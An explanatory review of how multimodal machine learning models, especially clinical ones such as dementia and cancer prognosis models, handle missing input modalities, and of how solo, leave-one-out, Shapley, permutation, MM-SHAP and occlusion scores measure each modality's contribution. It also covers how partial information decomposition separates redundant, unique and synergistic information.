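# Modality importance in multimodal models as inputs go missing: do attribution scores reveal complementary contributions?

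## What are multimodal models, missing inputs and contribution scores?

A multimodal model is a machine learning model that makes each prediction from several kinds of input, called modalities. In medicine, these might be brain scans, blood tests, clinical notes and genotype, and researchers hope that a model with all of them will predict better than a model with one. But hospitals rarely have every modality for every patient, so researchers want to know how much a model depends on each one and what happens when some are missing. Many use a contribution score, a number meant to measure how much a modality contributed to a prediction or to the model's performance.

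*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) presents a model of this sort for people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that may progress to dementia. The model estimates the probability that a person will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. It uses six modalities: demographics, cognitive test scores, brain measurements from MRI, a PET scan for the protein amyloid, protein levels in spinal fluid, and the number of copies the person carries of APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk. The data came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a research cohort set up to collect these measurements together. Even there, only 307 of 763 eligible participants had all six. PET was missing for 382 people, spinal fluid for 232, MRI for 20 and genotype for one. Some of these data are missing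 because amyloid PET is expensive and patients often decline a lumbar puncture, which is uncomfortable.

There were 166 participants with cognitive scores, an MRI and a genotype, but no PET scan or spinal fluid data. The model still has to produce a probability for each of them, so it needs a way to handle the two missing inputs.

### From separate inputs to one prediction

Scans, test scores and protein levels come in different shapes and units, so a multimodal model usually starts with one encoder per modality. An encoder is a part of the model, often a neural network, that turns raw measurements into a fixed-length list of numbers. Kamalov's encoders are small, and each produces a single list, called a token. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (Hooman, Larson and colleagues, 2026) uses larger encoders for intensive care data: one network for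 hourly vital signs and laboratory values, a language model for clinical notes and an image network for chest X-rays.

Fusion is the step that combines the modalities. Early fusion combines them at the start, as raw or lightly processed data. For example, *Multimodal neuroimaging and AI integration in cognitive disorders* (Dang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that merged MRI and PET scans pixel by pixel into one image and passed it to a single diagnostic network. Such a network needs both scans, properly aligned, for every patient.

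Late fusion trains a separate model for each source of data and combines their outputs. Dang and colleagues give the example of one MRI model and two models of cognitive test scores that voted on whether a person had mild cognitive impairment. If one model has no input, the others can still vote. But late fusion cannot detect a pattern that appears only when two modalities are analyzed together.

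Attention-based fusion, which reviewers class as a form of intermediate fusion, lets the modalities interact inside the model. For each token, the model computes weights over the available tokens and adds up their contents in proportion to those weights, so the weight on the MRI token can depend on the cognitive scores. Kamalov's model uses this kind of fusion. Alfattni (2026), in *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, cautions that attention maps are not by themselves causal or clinically valid explanations, though people are tempted to treat the weights as contribution scores because they are easy to extract.

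### What "missing" can mean

Papers often plot a quantity against increasing missingness, which can mean either that each patient lacks more modalities or that more patients lack a given modality. Kamalov increased the number of modalities absent for each patient. Demographics and cognition always stayed, and the experiment masked (deliberately withheld) every combination of the four costly modalities, which makes fifteen patterns. *Handling missing modalities in multimodal survival prediction for non-small cell lung cancer* instead masked one modality in a growing share of the test patients, until nobody had it. Midway along the axis, every patient in Kamalov's experiment lacks two of the four costly modalities, whereas in the lung cancer study some patients lack the chosen modality and others still have it.

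The difference can change the shape of the curve. When the lung cancer researchers masked CT scans, performance fell until about 75% of patients lacked one, then partly recovered at 100%. They measured performance with the C-index, which is based on how well a model ranks patients by survival. At 75%, the model has to rank patients with a CT scan against patients without one, but at 100% it no longer does, which may explain the dip. If so, the lowest point reflects the mixture of patients more than the value of a CT scan for any one of them.

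It also matters whether inputs are missing during training or after deployment. Wang, Pavlick and Singh (2026), in *Handling and Interpreting Missing Modalities in Patient Clinical Trajectories*, trained on MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records, where 86% of the stays they used had only one of five modalities. Hooman and colleagues used the same database but kept only stays with all three of their modalities and masked modalities only at test time, so their training data had no missing modalities.

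Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Loud or Silent?*, explain why one would test a trained model with an input missing. An electrocardiogram is available almost everywhere, whereas an echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart, needs equipment and expertise that many clinics lack. A hospital may therefore give only the electrocardiogram to a model trained on both. Retraining on electrocardiograms alone would show how good an electrocardiogram model can be, but not how the existing model behaves without the echocardiogram.

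*Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared text-and-image models with text-only models across 27 combinations of architecture and dataset. In 26 of them, the model trained on both text and images did best when it had both and worst when the image was missing, with the text-only model in between. Without the image, both models had the same text to work from, so the loss of information cannot explain why the text-and-image model did worse.

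Part of a modality can also be missing. *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (2026) tested models that predict the survival of lung and kidney cancer patients, and found that adding imaging and gene-expression data to clinical records brought only limited and inconsistent gains. After masking only the tumour-staging variables in the clinical records, the study found that the multimodal models held up better than the clinical-only model, and concluded that the other modalities "can partially compensate". How much a modality appears to add therefore depends on which features of the other modalities remain.

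Finally, an input may be missing because it was never collected or because it was deliberately masked. If Kamalov masks a PET scan that a participant did have, the scan can be put back to see what it would have changed, which is impossible for a participant who never had one. But participants with complete records may differ from the rest. By Kamalov's counts, 91 of the 307 participants with complete data (about 30%) developed dementia within 36 months, compared with 214 of the 456 with at least one gap (about 47%). Masking experiments on the complete group therefore involve people at lower risk.

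### Why the data are missing

Statisticians sort missing data by what determines the absence, using three categories that Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. Data are missing completely at random if the chance of absence has nothing to do with the patient. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a laboratory technician who forgets to record a result. Data are, confusingly, called missing at random if the chance of absence depends only on recorded information. *ICYM2I* (Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening, where doctors perform a biopsy only after an abnormal mammogram, so the recorded mammogram explains whether there is a biopsy. Data are missing not at random if the chance of absence depends on something unrecorded, often the missing value itself. Digitale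 and colleagues give the example of a doctor who expects a patient's lactate to be normal and so may not order the test. Researchers call this informative missingness, because the absence is itself evidence about the patient.

Kamalov describes the gaps in ADNI as missing not at random because the collection of PET and spinal fluid data depended on study phase, site and consent, but these reasons do not establish this under the formal definitions. If ADNI records phase and site, and missingness depends only on those two, the data would be missing at random. Consent changes the category only if the people who refused differ from the others in ways the records do not capture.

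The mechanism behind missing data in clinical records is rarely known and often mixed, according to *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data via Missingness Fingerprints*. Experimenters still tend to simulate the easiest case, in which data are missing completely at random. The same paper cites a review of 46 studies on filling gaps in health records, where 63% of the studies did this. Curation can also hide the problem. Choi and colleagues note that the makers of multimodal datasets often discard incomplete cases, which is harmless only if those cases resemble the ones they keep.

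### What the model receives instead

When a modality is missing, most models still need some input in its place, called the substitute. A missing PET scan has many possible substitutes.

| Substitute | What the model receives when there is no PET scan |
|---|---|
| Zeros or random values | Arbitrary numbers in place of the PET measurements or their encoding |
| Mean | The average PET measurements of the training patients |
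| Multiple imputation | Several plausible sets of PET measurements, estimated from the patient's other modalities; the model predicts from each and averages the results |
| Copied or generated data | PET data from a similar patient, or a synthetic scan that another model produces from the MRI |
| Learned token | One fixed list of numbers standing for "no PET", which the model learns during training |
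| Removed token | Nothing; the model works with a shorter sequence of tokens |
| Missingness indicator | The average measurements plus a flag that marks them as absent |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality*, survey the field and report that researchers often use zeros and random values as the baseline for comparison with more elaborate methods. The learned token is one such method, and a short formula describes it. Wang and colleagues compute the representation $h$ of a modality as

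$$h = m \cdot \mathrm{Encoder}(x) + (1 - m)\, t$$

where $x$ is the raw data, $t$ is the learned token and $m$ is 1 if the modality is present and 0 if it is absent. With $m = 0$ the encoder drops out of the calculation and the token takes its place. Every patient without that modality gets the same token.

Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* that filling in missing measurements distorts the relationships between features and makes predictions overconfident. Their Alzheimer's model instead uses masked attention, which limits the influence of missing entries on the calculation, so it can run without filling them in.

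A model trained only on complete inputs may handle any of these substitutes badly. The usual remedy is modality dropout, which masks modalities at random during training so that the model learns to predict without them. Wang and colleagues masked each modality with a probability of 0.15. *Learning Contrastive Multimodal Fusion with Improved Modality Dropout for Disease Detection* (2025) uses only two modalities, which made it practical to train on every combination at each step instead of sampling one. It also reports that the usual fixed zeros limited performance, so it replaces them with learned tokens.

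Modality dropout can fail to reproduce the way inputs go missing in practice. *ShapKO* (2026), for instance, masks modalities independently of the patient's data and outcome, so the masked inputs are missing completely at random, even where a hospital's missing inputs are not.

Accuracy gives little guidance on which substitute to use. Kamalov compared the mean, multiple imputation, a learned token, a removed token and a missingness indicator within the same architecture, using modality dropout to train the versions with a learned or removed token. With modalities masked, all five had an AUROC between 0.881 and 0.897. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who develops dementia above one who does not. Two teams that chose different substitutes could therefore report nearly the same accuracy even though their models treat an absent PET scan quite differently.

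### From rising scores to trust

Hooman and colleagues use contribution scores to draw conclusions about their model. The model sends information along ten routes, one for each modality alone, each ordered pair of modalities, and all three together. Each route gets a weight, and the weights sum to one for each patient and each predicted condition. To test the model, they mask a modality, disable every route that uses it, and rescale the remaining weights.

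When they masked clinical notes, the weights for predicting 25 medical conditions spread more evenly over the laboratory data and the X-rays, which they interpreted as "a compensatory shift toward the remaining modalities". AUROC also fell from 0.78 to 0.68. They treat large drops in performance as a sign of fragility, and stable performance that rests on complementary routes as a sign of "robust and clinically coherent reasoning".

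*The Application of Multimodal Data Fusion Algorithm MULTINet in Postoperative Risk Assessment* makes a similar argument about a model that estimates risk after heart-valve surgery. When a modality was absent, the model gave more attention weight to a learned representation of the combined modalities. The paper concludes that the model was compensating for the missing information and was therefore more robust and generalisable.

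Spelled out in full, the inference has five steps, though few papers state all of them.

1. A contribution score measures how much the model relies on a modality.
2. As missingness increases, the scores of the remaining modalities rise.
3. The rise shows that the remaining modalities are making up for the absent one.
4. Modalities that can do this are complementary.
5. A model that draws on complementary modalities deserves trust.

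This could go wrong in several ways. The score may track a quantity inside the model that has little effect on the prediction. If the scores must add up to a fixed total and the missing modality's score drops to zero, the other scores have to rise on average, whatever the model does. Whatever is substituted for the missing input may itself change the prediction. Modalities that can replace one another may be redundant, meaning they carry the same information, whereas complementary modalities each supply something the other cannot, alone or in combination. A model can also combine complementary evidence and still be wrong, or badly overconfident, about the patient.

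Researchers don't always see a rising score as a good sign. When Wang and colleagues removed the vital signs and laboratory values from one patient's record, the attention in one of their models shifted towards the patient's demographics, and the prediction changed from wrong to right. They still called the new reliance on demographics potentially dangerous.

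## How is the contribution of each modality measured?

Researchers usually score a modality by running a model on different subsets of its inputs and comparing the results. A value function, written $v(S)$, assigns a number to each subset $S$. For example, $v(\text{MRI, genotype})$ could be the risk of dementia that a model predicts for a patient from an MRI and a genotype alone. Two teams can get different scores for the same modality if they choose different value functions or compare different subsets.

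### Choosing a value function

The value can be a fixed model's prediction for one patient, meaning that researchers train the model once and then vary only its inputs. Kamalov, for example, uses the predicted probability of dementia when the model receives the modalities in $S$ and substitute inputs for the rest. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), which studies image-and-text classifiers, uses log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability. On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 67%, so the choice of scale can change which modality appears to matter most. On either scale, the value function measures how the inputs change the prediction, not whether the prediction is correct.

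The value can also be the performance of a fixed model over many patients, such as its accuracy or AUROC. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) describes predictive performance as the typical choice in multimodal learning. *ShapKO* evaluates the current model on a validation set, again with substitutes for the modalities outside $S$. The resulting scores measure how much the model's performance depends on each modality.

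A third option is to train a separate model for each subset of modalities and compare how well the models perform. This measures how useful a modality is to a model trained for the inputs it gets. It requires a lot of computation, since six modalities have 63 non-empty subsets. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) tried retraining after removing features, but because of the computation required, it did so for only some of the explanation methods it compared.

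Of these options, only the prediction is available for a single patient whose outcome nobody knows yet, because accuracy and AUROC compare predictions with real outcomes, with or without retraining. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Towards Balanced Active Learning for Multimodal Classification* when choosing which unlabelled examples to send to human annotators. They wanted to favour examples where both modalities contributed, but they couldn't compute accuracy without labels, so they used the probability of the model's most likely class as the value.

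With a fixed model, the value function also depends on the substitute. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) treats the choice of substitute as a convention for extending the model to subsets of its inputs. One trained model can therefore have many value functions, which agree when every input is present and differ elsewhere. (A later section looks at how far the substitute can distort the scores.)

A fixed model can also use a modality that a retrained model does just as well without. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, studied a model that watches a video of a social situation, reads a question and a proposed answer, and judges whether the answer is correct. Its accuracy was 67.4%. When they swapped in videos from other examples, accuracy fell by about 3 points, so the model made some use of the video. They then trained a new classifier on the proposed answers alone, without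 the video or the question, and it reached 68.7%. The correct answers tended to have a positive tone, and an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier got 66.7% without any training on the task.

Retraining can also hide a loss. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* suggests that removing predictors before retraining may reduce accuracy only slightly if a combination of the remaining predictors can replace them. A retrained model might do well without PET because it has learned to get similar information from spinal fluid, even if the existing model does badly without the scan.

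### Solo, leave-one-out and Shapley scores

The simplest comparison gives the model one modality and nothing else. The solo score of modality $i$ is its value alone, minus the value of having no modalities:

$$\text{solo}_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$$

The leave-one-out score starts from the other end. It is the value lost when one modality is removed and all the others stay:

$$\text{leave-one-out}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

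where $N$ is the full set of modalities.

These two scores can give very different results. Suppose a model has modalities A, B and C, and we measure its performance in, say, points of accuracy above chance. It scores 0 with no modalities, 6 with A or B alone, 2 with C alone, 8 with any two and 10 with all three.

A's solo score is 6 and C's is 2. Removing A from the full set leaves B and C, which together score 8, so A's leave-one-out score is only 2. B and C also have leave-one-out scores of 2. A is therefore much more important than C by solo score but equally important by leave-one-out score.

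The Shapley value is a compromise between the two. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the earnings of a group among its members. To compute it for a modality, imagine supplying the modalities one at a time, record how much the value rises when that modality arrives, and average over every possible order. With three modalities there are six orders:

| Order of arrival | Value that A adds | Value that C adds |
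|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4 | 2 |

A adds 6 when it comes before B and 2 when it comes after, so its Shapley value is 4. By symmetry, B's is also 4. C adds 2 in every order, so it scores 2 on all three measures.

The same calculation is usually written as a sum over subsets instead of orders:

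$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of modalities and $|S|$ is the number already present when $i$ is added. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the modalities in $S$ come before $i$. For A, the formula gives $\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 6 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 6 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2 = 4$.

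Shapley values always add up to the value of the full set minus the value of the empty set, which is 10 in this example. The solo scores add up to 14 and the leave-one-out scores to 6. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), which applies Shapley values to speech recognition from sound and video, lists this sum rule among the four properties that together uniquely determine the Shapley value. The other three are that inputs with the same effect get the same score, that an input with no effect gets zero, and that the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game.

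These properties make the Shapley value a consistent way to divide a total, but not the right number for every decision. In the example, A adds either 6 or 2, never its Shapley value of 4. A clinic that has no data on a patient and can afford only one test would want the solo score. A clinic that already has B and C and is considering A would want the leave-one-out score. The Shapley value averages over every order of adding the modalities, which includes both situations but also orders that may never occur in practice, such as doing a PET scan before asking the patient's age.

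The scores also differ in real models. In *Lluna*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested several models on every combination of MRI, PET and clinical rating scales, using ADNI data to predict who would progress to dementia. One model, which combines its inputs by attention pooling, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on people who progressed and on people who didn't) of 87.5% with all three inputs, 70% with the clinical scales alone, and 91.25% with MRI and PET but no clinical scales. If the value of having no inputs is 50%, the balanced accuracy of a constant guess, then the clinical scales have a solo score of +20 points, a leave-one-out score of −3.75 and a Shapley value of +2.5. The scales were a good guide on their own, but this model did slightly better without them when it had both scans. All the results in this comparison are multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests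 a small test set, so the minus sign may not mean much, but the gap between +20 and −3.75 is harder to attribute to chance.

*Merit* (2026) gives another example, from models that decode a person's attention using EEG (recordings of electrical activity in the brain), gaze, head movement and two other inputs. A model with only EEG was 19 points more accurate than with no input. In a model with all five inputs, the Shapley value of EEG was about 10 points. This value also varied with the training method. Two five-input models had accuracies of 72.8% and 72.5%, but EEG contributed 7.9 points in one and 11.8 in the other. Shapley values from a fixed model therefore describe how that model uses EEG, and a similarly accurate model may use it differently.

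Researchers can calculate Shapley values exactly when there are few modalities. Kamalov's six modalities have 64 subsets, counting the empty one, so 64 predictions per patient are enough. Individual words or image regions form far too many subsets to evaluate them all, so researchers sample the subsets. *Dr. SHAP-AV* used 2,000 samples.

### Scores based on accuracy

Much of current practice goes back to a few methods from the early 2020s. The Perceptual Score of Gat and colleagues is a leave-one-out score with an unusual substitute. To remove a modality, they permute it: each example keeps its other modalities but gets this one from a randomly chosen example in the test set. The score for modality $M$ is

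$$P_M = \frac{1}{Z}\,\big[\text{Acc}(\text{all modalities}) - \text{Acc}(M \text{ permuted})\big]$$

where $Z$ is a normalising factor that makes scores easier to compare. For comparisons across tasks, $Z$ is the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. For comparisons across models on one task, it is the accuracy of the model itself. The score can be negative if the modality confuses the model.

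They applied this to LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images. Its accuracy was 69.0%, but it fell to 36.5% with the wrong images and 27.4% with the wrong questions. These drops give scores, before normalising, of 32.5 points for images and 41.6 for questions. Another model, CSS, was state of the art on a benchmark designed to stop models from guessing the usual answer to each type of question. On yes/no questions, its accuracy was 83.1% with the right images and 82.5% with the wrong ones. Its accuracy alone would not have shown that it was hardly using the images for those questions.

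Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, replaced the leave-one-out comparison with the Shapley value. Their value function is the accuracy of a fixed model with zeros for a missing modality, and they divide the result by the model's full accuracy. They object that the Perceptual Score measures what a modality adds only when all the others are present. This is true, although they also write that the two kinds of contribution are the same when there are only two modalities, which their own formula contradicts. With two modalities, the Shapley value is the average of the solo score and the leave-one-out score, so it equals the leave-one-out score only if the solo score does too. Their results show the difference. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For one of their models, the first sentence had a permutation score of 42.9 and a Shapley score of 21.3. (The two scores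 also used different substitutes, which may account for some of the gap.)

For the case where every modality is missing, Hu and colleagues used the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, not the model's own accuracy. A model that receives only zeros gives the same answer every time, and that answer can depend on chance during training. This choice has a large effect on the scores. On a dataset of video clips labelled by sentiment, one of their models had an accuracy of 80.2%, but always guessing "positive" gave 71.0%, which left only about 9 points to divide between the modalities. Text was credited with 11.5% of the model's accuracy and audio with roughly zero. The low score makes text look unimportant, even though the model depends on it for nearly all of its improvement over guessing.

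### Scores based on predictions

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, argue that accuracy is the wrong measure of how much a model uses a modality. If a model relies on an image but misinterprets it and answers incorrectly, its answer will probably still be incorrect without the image. Accuracy is then zero in both cases, so the image gets a contribution score of zero even though the model relied on it.

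A second objection concerns models that judge whether a caption matches an image. Given a photo of a dog and a caption about a cat, a good model compares the two and reports a mismatch. If a researcher deletes the photo, the model will still report a mismatch, because a blank image doesn't match the caption either. Accuracy doesn't change, so the image scores zero, even though the model needed it to make the original comparison.

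MM-SHAP therefore uses the model's output as the value, for instance the predicted probability that the caption matches. It treats each piece of text and each patch of the image as a separate player and estimates a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for each one. It then adds up the absolute values within each modality and converts the totals to shares:

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|, \qquad \Phi_I = \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|, \qquad \text{text share} = \frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T + \Phi_I}$$

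Across a benchmark of captions with small errors, the text share averaged 51% for CLIP, 42% for LXMERT and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF. Parcalabescu and Frank found that the modality a model leans towards depends on the model. Earlier studies had each concluded that such models generally lean towards one modality, but had disagreed about which one.

They also compared MM-SHAP with the Perceptual Score for LXMERT answering questions about images. The Perceptual Score favours text, 41.6 to 32.5, while MM-SHAP puts the text share at 51.5%, which they call balanced. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the Perceptual Scores convert to a text share of 56%. The two methods also measure different things, since the Perceptual Score is based on correct answers and MM-SHAP counts any change in the output.

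The case against accuracy is convincing when the aim is to find out what drives a model's output, but weaker when the aim is to find out whether a modality helps patients. A PET scan that moves every prediction by 20 points in random directions would have a large MM-SHAP share, and only a measure of performance would show that the scan was useless.

### What absolute values, percentages and sums leave out

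MM-SHAP takes the absolute values of the Shapley values, adds them up for each modality, and converts the totals to percentages. Many other methods use at least one of these steps, and each step loses information.

Taking absolute values removes the direction of a contribution, but it stops opposite effects from cancelling out in an average. If PET raises the predicted risk by 0.2 for one patient and lowers it by 0.2 for another, its average signed contribution is zero even though PET mattered to both. However, the sign can be the most important part of a score, particularly when the score measures a contribution to accuracy. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) computed Shapley values for ten models by comparing clean inputs with corrupted ones. For Gemini 2.0, an older Google model, the values in one set of tests were 0.07 for vision, −0.24 for audio and 0.25 for text. On average, clean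 audio made the model less accurate than corrupted audio did. With absolute values, audio would account for 43% of the total, nearly as much as text, and readers couldn't tell that it reduced accuracy.

Negative values also make percentages awkward. Gemini 2.0's three scores add up to only 0.08, so text's share would be more than 300%. The benchmark leaves out percentages for any model with a negative score, which seems sensible. *ShapKO* shifts all the values until none is negative, then normalises them to decide how often to mask each modality during training. Only the ranking of the modalities may matter for that purpose, but if the shifted shares were used to measure contribution, they would depend partly on the size of the shift.

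A percentage doesn't show the size of the total, even when every score is positive. Suppose PET moves one patient's predicted risk by 0.20 out of a total movement of 0.40, and another patient's by 0.02 out of 0.04. PET's share is 50% for both patients, but it could have changed the treatment of only the first. One version of ALBEF in the MM-SHAP experiments rejected every correct caption, so the text and image made no difference to its classifications. Its text share was still 62%, similar to that of versions that could do the task.

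*Which Modality Decides?* normalises absolute values for its charts but keeps the signed scores for analysis. It also reports a separate term for the joint effect of image and text. This term is a kind of interaction index, which the next section explains.

Adding up feature scores within each modality can inflate the total for a modality that has many more features than the others. For example, a model might take nine MRI measurements and one genotype, and output 1 if it has all ten and 0 if any is missing. If each modality is treated as one player, MRI and genotype are equally necessary, and each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. If each feature is treated as one player, each gets 1/10, so MRI's total is 9/10. The model is the same in both cases, and MRI's score rises only because its measurements are counted as separate players.

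Summing absolute values makes this worse. If half of the MRI measurements raise the risk and half lower it by the same amount, their combined effect is zero, but the absolute values of their effects add up to a large contribution. Sampling error also accumulates, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel.

To address the problem with feature counts, Parcalabescu and Frank used more and smaller image patches for longer captions, so that the text and the image had a similar number of parts. They usually used 16 patches. This is a reasonable fix for images, which can be divided into any number of patches, but it helps less with a genotype, which is a single number. Kamalov avoids the problem by treating each modality as one player.

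### Occlusion scores in three medical tasks

Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are you looking at?*, developed an occlusion-based score for medical models. It works by covering small parts of the input and doesn't require outcomes or access to the model's internals.

They start with the model's output for a patient, using the complete data. Then they cover one part of one modality, such as a patch of an X-ray or a word in a report, run the model again and record the absolute change in the output. They do this for each part in turn, add up the changes within the modality and average over patients. Dividing by the total for all modalities gives a share:

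$$m_i = \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}, \qquad d_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{h_i}\big|p^{k} - p^{k}_{i,l}\big|$$

where $p^k$ is the output for patient $k$, $p^k_{i,l}$ is the output with part $l$ of modality $i$ covered, $N$ is the number of patients and $h_i$ is the number of parts. If the output has several components, they add up the changes in all of them. A covered patch of an image gets the average pixel value of that image, and a covered number gets its average over the dataset.

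They tested the score on three tasks. The first was to identify chest conditions from an X-ray and its report, using 3,677 pairs with the condition names removed from the text. The second was to identify eye diseases from 16,266 retinal photographs and a short table of facts such as age and diabetes status. The third was to predict the time to relapse in 444 people with head and neck cancer, using tumour outlines from CT scans and a table of clinical data.

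For the images they used either a ResNet, an older type of network that builds up an image from local patterns, or a vision transformer (ViT), which relates patches of the image to one another by attention. For the text or table they used a simple network called an MLP or, for some of the X-ray models, the language model Llama 2. They also trained each component separately on its own modality. This allows a comparison between occlusion scores from a fixed model and the performance of retrained models:

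| Task | Model | Image share | Text or table share | Performance with both | Image only | Text or table only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | ResNet + Llama 2 | 18% | 82% | 0.927 | 0.677 | 0.941 |
| Chest X-ray | ViT + Llama 2 | 13% | 87% | 0.966 | 0.629 | 0.941 |
| Chest X-ray | ResNet + MLP | 59% | 41% | 0.892 | 0.677 | 0.921 |
| Chest X-ray | ViT + MLP | 2% | 98% | 0.904 | 0.629 | 0.921 |
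| Retina | ResNet + MLP | 92% | 8% | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.669 |
| Retina | ViT + MLP | 67% | 33% | 0.798 | 0.724 | 0.669 |
| Head and neck cancer | ResNet + MLP | 65% | 35% | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.572 |
| Head and neck cancer | ViT + MLP | 0% | 100% | 0.605 | 0.678 | 0.572 |

Performance is AUROC for the first two tasks and the C-index for the third.

Two of the networks, both combining a ViT with an MLP, collapsed onto one modality, meaning that they used almost nothing else. The chest X-ray network took 98% of its contribution from the report, and the head and neck cancer network made no use of the images. The ResNet with an MLP, trained on the same cancer data, took 65% of its contribution from the images, so the data alone can't explain the collapse.

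The two collapses look alike in the occlusion scores, but the last columns of the table suggest that they had different consequences. For chest X-rays, the report was far more informative than the image, so a network that relied on the report was using the better source. In the cancer task, the combined network relied entirely on the tabular data, even though the ViT did better from images alone (0.678) than the MLP did from tabular data alone (0.572). The combined network scored 0.605, worse than the image-only network. With retrained models as the value function, adding the tabular data to the images has a leave-one-out score of −0.073, while the occlusion score attributes the entire contribution to the tabular data. The test set had only 89 patients, so these figures are rough.

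Gapp and colleagues suggest that modalities with higher occlusion scores tend to perform better alone, but note that this isn't a formal validation. This pattern holds for six of the eight networks. The exceptions are the cancer network that collapsed and the ResNet with an MLP on chest X-rays, where the image had an occlusion score of 59% although the report alone gave much better predictions.

That second exception may have more to do with the score than with the network. For the result in the table, Gapp and colleagues divided each X-ray into 196 patches and each report into single words. In an appendix, they tried other numbers of parts on the same network and data. With 16 parts for each modality, the image share fell from 59% to 24%. They describe 16 as reasonable and balanced, because finer divisions tend to overestimate the image's share and coarser ones the text's. But nobody knows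 the true shares, so it is hard to say what counts as an overestimate.

The number of parts matters so much because the formula adds up the changes from all the parts without dividing by how many there are, so 196 small changes can outweigh a few large ones. Covering one part at a time can also understate a modality's contribution if its parts repeat one another. When a shadow on the lung extends over several patches, covering any one of them may change very little because the model still has the rest. Each part in effect gets a leave-one-out score, with the same flaw that made A look no more important than C.

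## What makes two modalities complementary, and can a score show it?

Two modalities are complementary if each provides information the other cannot. For example, a PET scan might reveal amyloid that no cognitive test can detect, or it might help only in combination with a genotype. But a modality can also receive a high contribution score by repeating useful information that the model already gets from another source. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a definition of shared information and a score that reflects it.

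### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the amount needed to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The mutual information $I(X_1;Y)$ is the average amount that modality $X_1$ reveals about an outcome $Y$. In 2010, Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two modalities jointly provide into four parts:

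$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

$R$ is redundant information, which either modality provides. $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the unique information in each modality, and $S$ is synergistic information, which only the two together provide. A modality on its own provides its redundant and unique parts:

$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2$$

That makes three equations with four unknowns, so someone has to define one of the parts before anyone can calculate the others. Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, start from decisions. If $X_1$ has unique information, there must be some decision that a person could make better with $X_1$ than with $X_2$. Whether such a decision exists depends on how each modality separately relates to the outcome, and not on how the modalities relate to each other. They therefore consider every joint distribution $q$ that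 preserves the two separate relationships, and take the smallest amount that $X_1$ adds to $X_2$ under any of them:

$$U_1 = \min_{q}\, I_q(X_1;Y \mid X_2)$$

*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) brought this definition into multimodal machine learning and introduced ways to estimate the four parts for large datasets.

The table illustrates the parts with small cases. Each modality is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the two bits are independent except in the first row.

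| Outcome | Redundant | Unique to $X_1$ | Unique to $X_2$ | Synergistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: both modalities are the same bit, and the outcome equals it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The outcome equals $X_1$, and $X_2$ is irrelevant | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The outcome consists of both bits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| XOR: the outcome is 1 if the bits differ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND: the outcome is 1 if both bits are 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.81 |

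With XOR, knowing one input bit leaves the outcome at fifty-fifty and knowing both determines it, so all of the information is synergistic. With AND, each bit alone provides 0.31 bits of information about the outcome. The two inputs relate to the outcome in exactly the same way, so neither is more useful than the other for any decision. This means neither has unique information, so the 0.31 bits are redundant and the remaining 0.5 bits are synergistic.

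Liang and colleagues list these AND values as exact. Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025) use the same definition in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, but write that with AND "some unique information is present", because a 0 in either input forces the output to be 0. This applies equally to both inputs, so the definition counts the information as redundant.

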